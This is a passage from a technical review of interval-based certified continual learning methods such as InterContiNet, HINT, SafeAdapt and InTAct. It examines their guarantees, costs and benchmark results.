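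The floors also help to explain the class-incremental scores. If the MNIST runs met their threshold of 0.8, each task kept at least 80% of the accuracy it had right after training. A final average of 40.73% then means that accuracy right after training averaged at most about 51% (ignoring the difference between training and test images). If the network learned the first pair of digits almost perfectly, the other four pairs averaged at most about 39% right after training. The same calculation for FashionMNIST gives about 24%. InterContiNet therefore seems to keep the first pair and largely fail to learn the rest, whereas SGD learns each new pair and loses the old ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe a likely cause from their own class-incremental experiments with weight boxes. After the first task, the network is strongly biased towards the classes it has seen, and the weights may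 have to move further than the box allows before it can predict any others.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also criticize the learning rates for the radii, listed in the last column of the table, which run from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. They read this range as a symptom of numerical instability and attribute it to interval bounds that become so loose, even in moderately large networks, that only extremely small steps work. InterContiNet uses separate rates because, according to the paper, the ordinary and worst-case losses differ by orders of magnitude.

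The large rates are more reasonable than they look, because the sigmoid is almost flat at ν = 5, with a slope of 0.0066, and ν needs big steps before a radius changes noticeably. The tiny rates are harder to justify. In single precision, the default in PyTorch, which these experiments use, changes smaller than about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to a number near 5 are lost to rounding. At a rate of 10⁻²⁰, ν therefore moves only if its gradient exceeds about 2 × 10¹³. Gradients of that size are conceivable, since the original AlexNet has eight layers of weights, and if each layer made the intervals 100 times wider, the total factor would be 10¹⁶. If the gradients were smaller, the radii hardly moved, the loop ran out of epochs, and the run may not have reached even its 10% floor.

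### Changing the threshold

The authors varied the threshold on FashionMNIST in the domain-incremental scenario. The network reached 95.3% on the first task, so a threshold of 0.95 sets a floor of 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%, for accuracy on that task. Higher thresholds led to less forgetting of the first task and lower accuracy on later ones, as expected from the theory.

Accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout, even with a threshold of 0.05, which guarantees only 4.8%. The authors rightly warn that this performance isn't guaranteed and might get worse with further training. The certificate also can't be what preserved the accuracy in that run. These tasks are fairly forgiving (SGD averages 82.77% on them without any protection), and the small learning rate for the centres, 0.001 in the main FashionMNIST runs, may have helped. Good retention by InterContiNet is therefore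 weak evidence that its bounds prevent forgetting.

### Does the box collapse?

In the same experiment, the authors tracked the size of the box by adding up all the radii. They chose this sum over the volume because the volume drops to zero as soon as a single weight has no room left. The sum fell mainly during the radius phases, and much faster at high thresholds, but some room remained even at the strictest setting.

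The total width of the intervals can be large even when the network has little room to learn. The weight on a pixel that is black in every training image multiplies zero, so its interval can be any width without loosening the bounds. Such weights can keep the total high while the weights that the next task needs have almost stopped moving.

The longer test used CIFAR-100, with 20 tasks. InterContiNet performed about as well as the other methods that restrict weights, and it could still learn new tasks at the end. LwF again beat all of them by a very wide margin. The authors conclude that intervals don't necessarily exhaust plasticity faster than soft penalties do, and they point out that EWC's accumulated penalties or PackNet's shrinking supply of free weights can also stop a network from learning.

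But the test was easy for the box. The threshold was 0.05, so the radius phase had little need to shrink the box further once it had certified one training image in twenty. Each task also added a new output layer outside the box, which can learn something from the existing features even if every other weight is frozen. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a box that guaranteed a useful level of accuracy would leave enough room to learn 20 tasks.

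### What it costs

InterContiNet stores the old centre and radius of every weight, so a network with D weights needs 2D extra numbers, however many tasks it has learned. Online EWC needs the same amount, because it stores the last weights and their importance. The MNIST network has about 478,000 weights, so it needs about 957,000 extra numbers, as many as the pixels in 1,220 MNIST images.

The centre phase takes as much computation as ordinary training. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated that the interval calculations in the radius phase take about three times the usual computation, but they expected this phase to be a small part of the total, comparable to the importance calculation in EWC.

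A later measurement doesn't support that estimate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues timed several methods on two Split MNIST tasks, averaging over 50 runs. InterContiNet took 70.1 seconds, EWC 15.2 and plain SGD 16.1. EWC's extra work was too small to show up in the timings. InterContiNet spent 51.8 seconds, almost three quarters of its total, computing the safe box. The remaining 18.3 seconds are close to the time for SGD, so the InterContiNet authors were right that the centre phase adds little. The length of the radius phase, and therefore the ratio, depends on the implementation and on settings such as the threshold and number of epochs.

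## Comparisons with other interval methods

InterContiNet has to control an interval for every weight at once, about 478,000 of them on Split MNIST. Later researchers either moved the intervals to a space with fewer dimensions or looked for a better way to find the region of allowed weights. They mostly report better results, but often with a weaker guarantee or an easier test.

### Intervals on a task code

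*HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska et al., 2024) uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. This second network, the target network, classifies the images. The hypernetwork's input is an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents a task. HINT puts the intervals on this embedding, which has only 72 numbers in the task-incremental MNIST test. The hypernetwork passes the intervals through its layers to produce an interval for every target weight. From there the calculation is the same as InterContiNet's, and training minimises a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case losses.

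All tasks share the hypernetwork, so training on a new task can change the weights it generates for an old one. HINT discourages this with a penalty that compares the weights generated before and after the change, at the two end points and the centre of each old embedding's box. The penalty requires no old data.

If the task is named at test time, HINT uses that task's embedding and gets a separate set of weights for it. In the class-incremental scenario it first guesses the task, using the entropy (uncertainty) of the predictions. In the domain-incremental scenario it uses a single network for all tasks, generated from what Krukowski and colleagues call a universal embedding. For this to exist, the embedding boxes of all tasks must overlap. With M coordinates and a width setting γ, each interval has

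centre (γ/M) · cos(a) and radius γ/M,

where a is a trained number. The centre is never further from zero than the radius, so every interval contains zero and the boxes always overlap. On Split MNIST, γ is 15 and M is 24, which gives a radius of 0.625. If two tasks have centres 0.5 and −0.4 on some coordinate, their intervals are [−0.125, 1.125] and [−1.025, 0.225], and they share [−0.125, 0.225]. After the last task, the hypernetwork turns the centre of the shared box into one set of weights, and the user can delete the hypernetwork.

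The overlap doesn't ensure that these weights perform well. On CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, the universal network reached only about 15% accuracy. It learned the first task but struggled with the rest, and Krukowski and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes per task.

They compare HINT with the scores that InterContiNet's authors published (average accuracy in per cent):

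| Test | InterContiNet | HINT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, task | 98.93 | 99.75 |
| MNIST, domain | 77.77 | 79.29 |
| MNIST, class | 40.73 | 55.37 or 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10, task | 72.64 | 90.91 |
| CIFAR-10, domain | 69.48 | 74.01 |
| CIFAR-10, class | 19.07 | 24.19 or 72.87 |
| CIFAR-100, task | 42.0 | 79.23 |

The class-incremental rows have two figures for HINT because two tables in the preprint disagree. The higher figures are probably mislabeled domain-incremental results, since they are close to the domain-incremental scores and the text discusses them alongside the universal embedding. If the lower figures are correct, HINT still beats InterContiNet, but its 24.19% on CIFAR-10 is not much more than a network would score by solving only one of the five tasks.

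HINT's big gains over InterContiNet are in the task-incremental scenario, and they may have little to do with intervals. InterContiNet uses one set of weights for all tasks, apart from the output layers, whereas HINT generates a new set for each task. HNET, an earlier hypernetwork method without intervals, scored 99.79% on the same MNIST test, slightly more than HINT. For the CIFAR comparison, Krukowski and colleagues also added batch normalisation, which InterContiNet could not use, to AlexNet, although they halved the width of two of its layers.

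For convolutional networks, HINT runs the target network twice, once with all weights at their lower ends and once with all at their upper ends, and treats the two results for each logit as its interval. It uses this shortcut instead of calculating proper bounds because batch normalisation has no simple interval version. The shortcut can miss most of the range. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight lies in [1, 2] and the second in [−2, −1], and the output is their product. Both runs give −2, but weights within these intervals can produce anything from −4 to −1. Krukowski and colleagues prove that the shortcut's range always lies inside the full interval range. A certificate needs a range that contains every possible output, so HINT's CIFAR scores have no certified lower bound.

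Even with proper intervals, the guarantee is conditional. The theorem assumes that the final hypernetwork still generates good weights from every old embedding's box, and concludes that weights from the overlap are good for all the tasks. But a guarantee should cover whether the hypernetwork still does this after later training, and only the soft penalty encourages it. The HINT paper acknowledges that the guarantee holds only while the penalty remains effective. In its test with 100 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels in a different order, later training noticeably reduced accuracy on earlier tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call HINT "not strictly sound" for this reason and leave it out of their comparison.

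One could fix this for fully connected networks by storing the weight intervals certified for each old task and checking that the hypernetwork's current output still lies inside them. This would need no old data, but it would again require storing two numbers per weight, which HINT was meant to avoid.

### The largest safe box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, like InterContiNet, constrain the weights. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region around the current weights in which every setting of the weights meets some requirement, such as 90% accuracy on the old task. InterContiNet's box is one example. They look for the largest such region, because enlarging a region can never make the best solution inside it worse for the next task.

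The largest region of any shape is impractical to compute, so they mostly use boxes. Their algorithm works with the quantity

L = size of the box + λ · (δ − worst-case error),

where δ is the permitted error, interval arithmetic supplies the worst case, and λ is a price for breaking the limit. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It raises λ if the worst-case error exceeds δ and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero. Then it moves the ends of the intervals in the direction that increases L. The box grows while the price is low, and a rising price pushes it back once it has grown too far. (The printed update rules have both signs the wrong way round for this formula.) Accuracy changes in jumps, which gradient methods can't use, so the search uses the average probability assigned to the correct label. A final pass then certifies the box using true accuracy.

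Any training method can then compute an update, and a projection moves each weight outside its interval back to the nearest end. For example, if the interval is [0.7, 0.9] and the update gives 0.95, the projection sets the weight to 0.9. Inside the interval, training runs at its normal speed, whereas InterContiNet's change of variables slows training as the intervals narrow.

After each task, the method computes a new box around the new weights and intersects it with the old one. The intervals needn't be symmetric, so the method can preserve more of the old box. When a weight moves from 0.8 to 0.85 in [0.7, 0.9], InterContiNet loses at least half of the interval, but this method can keep all of it if the whole interval also works for the new task. With stored examples from old tasks, it can also recompute the box around the current weights, which allows the box to grow. The certificate then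 depends on how well the stored examples represent those tasks.

Some smaller boxes are more useful than the largest one. In one run, the box kept growing for 1,000 steps, but the boxes that gave the best accuracy on the second task appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues think the search gives more and more room to weights that hardly affect the output, and almost none to those the next task needs. They therefore stop the search early, save several boxes along the way and choose among them during later training.

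Another of their experiments shows how much it matters which weights have room to change. In class-incremental Split MNIST, an ordinary box allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. They then used a sample of the second task's data to find the weights that mattered for it and froze the other 82.5%, so that the search gave room only to the useful ones. Accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. Without data from the next task, the best result was 39%. A deployed system would rarely have such data in advance, so the 20% and 39% are more realistic.

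### The reruns of InterContiNet

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reran InterContiNet on Split MNIST, using a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. They averaged the results over 100 runs with random pairs of digits. All the methods did well in the task-incremental scenario, but accuracy fell as tasks accumulated in the other two scenarios. The researchers describe their own method as competitive in both of those, and better at retaining the first task in the domain-incremental scenario.

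They say that InterContiNet was "highly prone to constraint collapse", because its certified minimum accuracy was very close to its actual accuracy. That closeness is good for the old task, but it suggests that the box of allowed weights had shrunk to little more than the current weights, leaving no room to learn the next task. On CIFAR-10, they report that InterContiNet adapted poorly across scenarios, which they attribute to numerical instability and sensitivity to settings. They plot the accuracies but don't tabulate them, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

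The collapse may be partly due to the settings. For Split MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reused the radius learning rates from the InterContiNet paper, which were tuned for a different, fully connected network. At the domain-incremental rate of 1,000, a gradient of 0.01 moves ν from 5 to −5 in one step, and the radius drops from 99% of the available room to less than 1%. The radius phase stops once accuracy reaches the threshold, so a radius that has shrunk too far stays too small.

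The list of settings also gives no accuracy threshold for InterContiNet and a batch size of one million, although a task has only about 12,000 images. If that batch size were correct, InterContiNet would have had one training step per epoch, or 5 to 15 per task, against roughly 940 for the competing method. The measured running times make this unlikely, but the reruns are still better evidence that InterContiNet is hard to tune than that its boxes must collapse.

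Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also object that InterContiNet searches for just any valid box. This is only partly fair, because InterContiNet's radius phase starts with a large box and shrinks it only as far as the threshold requires, which favours large boxes. But the loss it minimises doesn't reward size, and InterContiNet has no way to detect when it has shrunk one weight's interval more than necessary. The newer search by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can enlarge an interval again, and in the timing test it found a box in 12.9 seconds, a quarter of InterContiNet's time. It can still reach only a local optimum, though, and they deliberately stop it before that point.

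Their larger tests mostly avoid the main difficulty of interval bounds, which is that they widen with depth. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet18, a much deeper network than AlexNet, but froze it after the first task and certified only a small classifier on top. (The main text describes this classifier as a single linear layer, and the appendix as a small multilayer network.) The frozen part can't forget, and it passes exact numbers to the classifier, so the bounds can widen only within the classifier. The certificate is valid and this is a sensible way to use the method, but it doesn't show that one could certify a deep network while training all of it.

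The same applies to their tests with language models. They trained a linear layer to detect toxic comments from the output of frozen models that convert text into lists of numbers, and certified a box for that layer. They then updated the layer on five other hate-speech datasets, and the certified floors were well above trivial, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new data. They suggest that a company could let customers fine-tune a language model while guaranteeing that it keeps its safety training, but they did not update any language model's own weights.

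### From classifiers to agents

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same box search to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state. The agent's policy, here a neural network, gives each action a probability. Certifying a policy is harder because changing it also changes which states the agent visits, so old data may no longer represent those states.

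SafeAdapt avoids this by listing every state with at least one unsafe action and requiring the policy's most probable action to be safe in each of them. An engineer supplies the rule that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. For the search, the method uses a smoother condition, which requires the total probability of a state's m safe actions to exceed m/(1 + m) (75% for three safe actions). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(1 + m), and all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe.

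The search maximises the sum of the logarithms of the radii. Doubling a small radius adds as much to this sum as doubling a large one, which discourages very large radii for a few unimportant weights. Training on the new task projects the policy back into the box after every update.

This guarantee is stronger than a lower bound on performance in image classification. A certificate for images covers a sample and needs a statistical margin to extend to new images, but here the list of dangerous states is complete. The theorem guarantees that the agent never takes an action marked unsafe on the old task. It requires finitely many states and actions, at least one safe action in every state, an initial policy that already meets the threshold, and an agent that always takes its most probable action.

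Anisimov and colleagues tested this on two small grid worlds, with ten runs each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and the holes move between tasks. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones.

| Measure after training on the new task | No protection | EWC | SafeAdapt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen Lake: dangerous states handled safely | 88% | 94% | 100% |
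| Frozen Lake: old-task episodes without a violation | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake: reward on old task (1.00 before) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Frozen Lake: reward on new task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple: dangerous states handled safely | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: old-task episodes without a violation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: reward on old task (1.96 before) | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
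| Poisoned Apple: reward on new task | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The box clearly succeeded in Frozen Lake, where it did not reduce performance on the new task. On larger versions, safety stayed perfect, but performance on the new task dropped a little at 8 × 8 squares. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt kept the agent safe, but the agent lost more than half of its reward on the old task, as much as it did when trained with no protection. The certificate covered only safety, so the agent could still forget how to collect apples.

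In worlds this small, the engineer's rule could also block unsafe actions while the agent runs. Anisimov and colleagues reply that such a filter has to stay in place permanently and can hide that the policy has forgotten how to behave safely. Their method currently needs a complete list of dangerous states, which rules out most continuous settings, such as driving.

### Intervals on activations

A network can keep its old answers even if its weights change a lot, as long as the changes cancel out on the old inputs. *InTAct*, a later method by Krukowski and colleagues, uses this by putting the intervals on activations, the values that pass between layers. They designed it for prompt-based learning, which freezes a large pretrained image model, steers it with a few trained vectors called prompts, and keeps training a classifier on top.

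After each task, InTAct records the range of each feature that reaches the classifier, leaving out the top and bottom 5% of values. It then widens the stored ranges to cover the new task, so the protected region grows with each task, whereas InterContiNet's box shrinks.

For a linear layer, changing the weights by ΔW and the biases by Δb changes the output at features z by ΔW·z + Δb. Interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum and maximum of each output's change over the protected region, and InTAct penalises the squares of both. Suppose a single feature ranges from 1 to 3, its weight rises by 0.2 and the bias falls by 0.4. The output then changes by between −0.2 and 0.2 inside the region, but by 1.6 at a feature value of 10, where there was no old data, so the layer has learned something new there with little effect on the old task.

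Under the theorem, if the penalty is at most ε, the output changes by at most a constant times √ε inside the region, and this limit grows with distance from the region. The constant can be large. For N outputs and a penalty weight λ, the definition of the penalty gives a limit of √(Nε/λ) inside the region. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of 200 kinds of object, λ was 0.001. Even a penalty of 0.0001 would allow a single logit to change by about 4.5, enough to alter many answers.

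The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time, and it holds only if old inputs keep producing features inside the region as the prompts change. A second penalty encourages this. After the last task on ImageNet-R, 96.1% to 97.0% of the old feature values were still inside the region. But each image has hundreds of features, so most images probably had at least a few outside it. InTAct therefore provides no certified lower bound on accuracy, and it describes its guarantee as local and conditional.

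InTAct's benefit varies. Krukowski and colleagues added it to KA-Prompt, the strongest existing method in their comparison, and average accuracy over four domain-incremental benchmarks rose from 71.30% to 71.89%. They took the KA-Prompt scores from its original paper, which averaged three runs, while their own results averaged ten. The gain was 1.39 percentage points on ImageNet-R and 0.05 on DomainNet. They suggest that the gain is small because KA-Prompt already limits changes to the classifier by averaging its weights over time. Three methods without this feature gained between 4.1 and 13.0 points when combined with InTAct. Removing the interval penalty from one of these combinations lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.48 points, more than removing any other component. They did not test InterContiNet on these benchmarks.

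Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, also put intervals on neurons, but they start from a network that a verification tool has already checked. ("Regression" here means losing behaviour that used to be correct, as in software.) The tool's proof provides a range for each neuron, and they use these ranges to guide retraining and to check the network afterwards. If a proof no longer holds, they try to verify the property again or adjust the neurons' biases to restore it. They report preserving every verified property on four datasets, whereas ordinary retraining lost all 50 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each property covers only one chosen image, and means that the network's answer for it survives tiny changes to its pixels. The method drops any proof that it can't restore, so users learn only after retraining which properties survived, whereas with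 a weight box they know beforehand.
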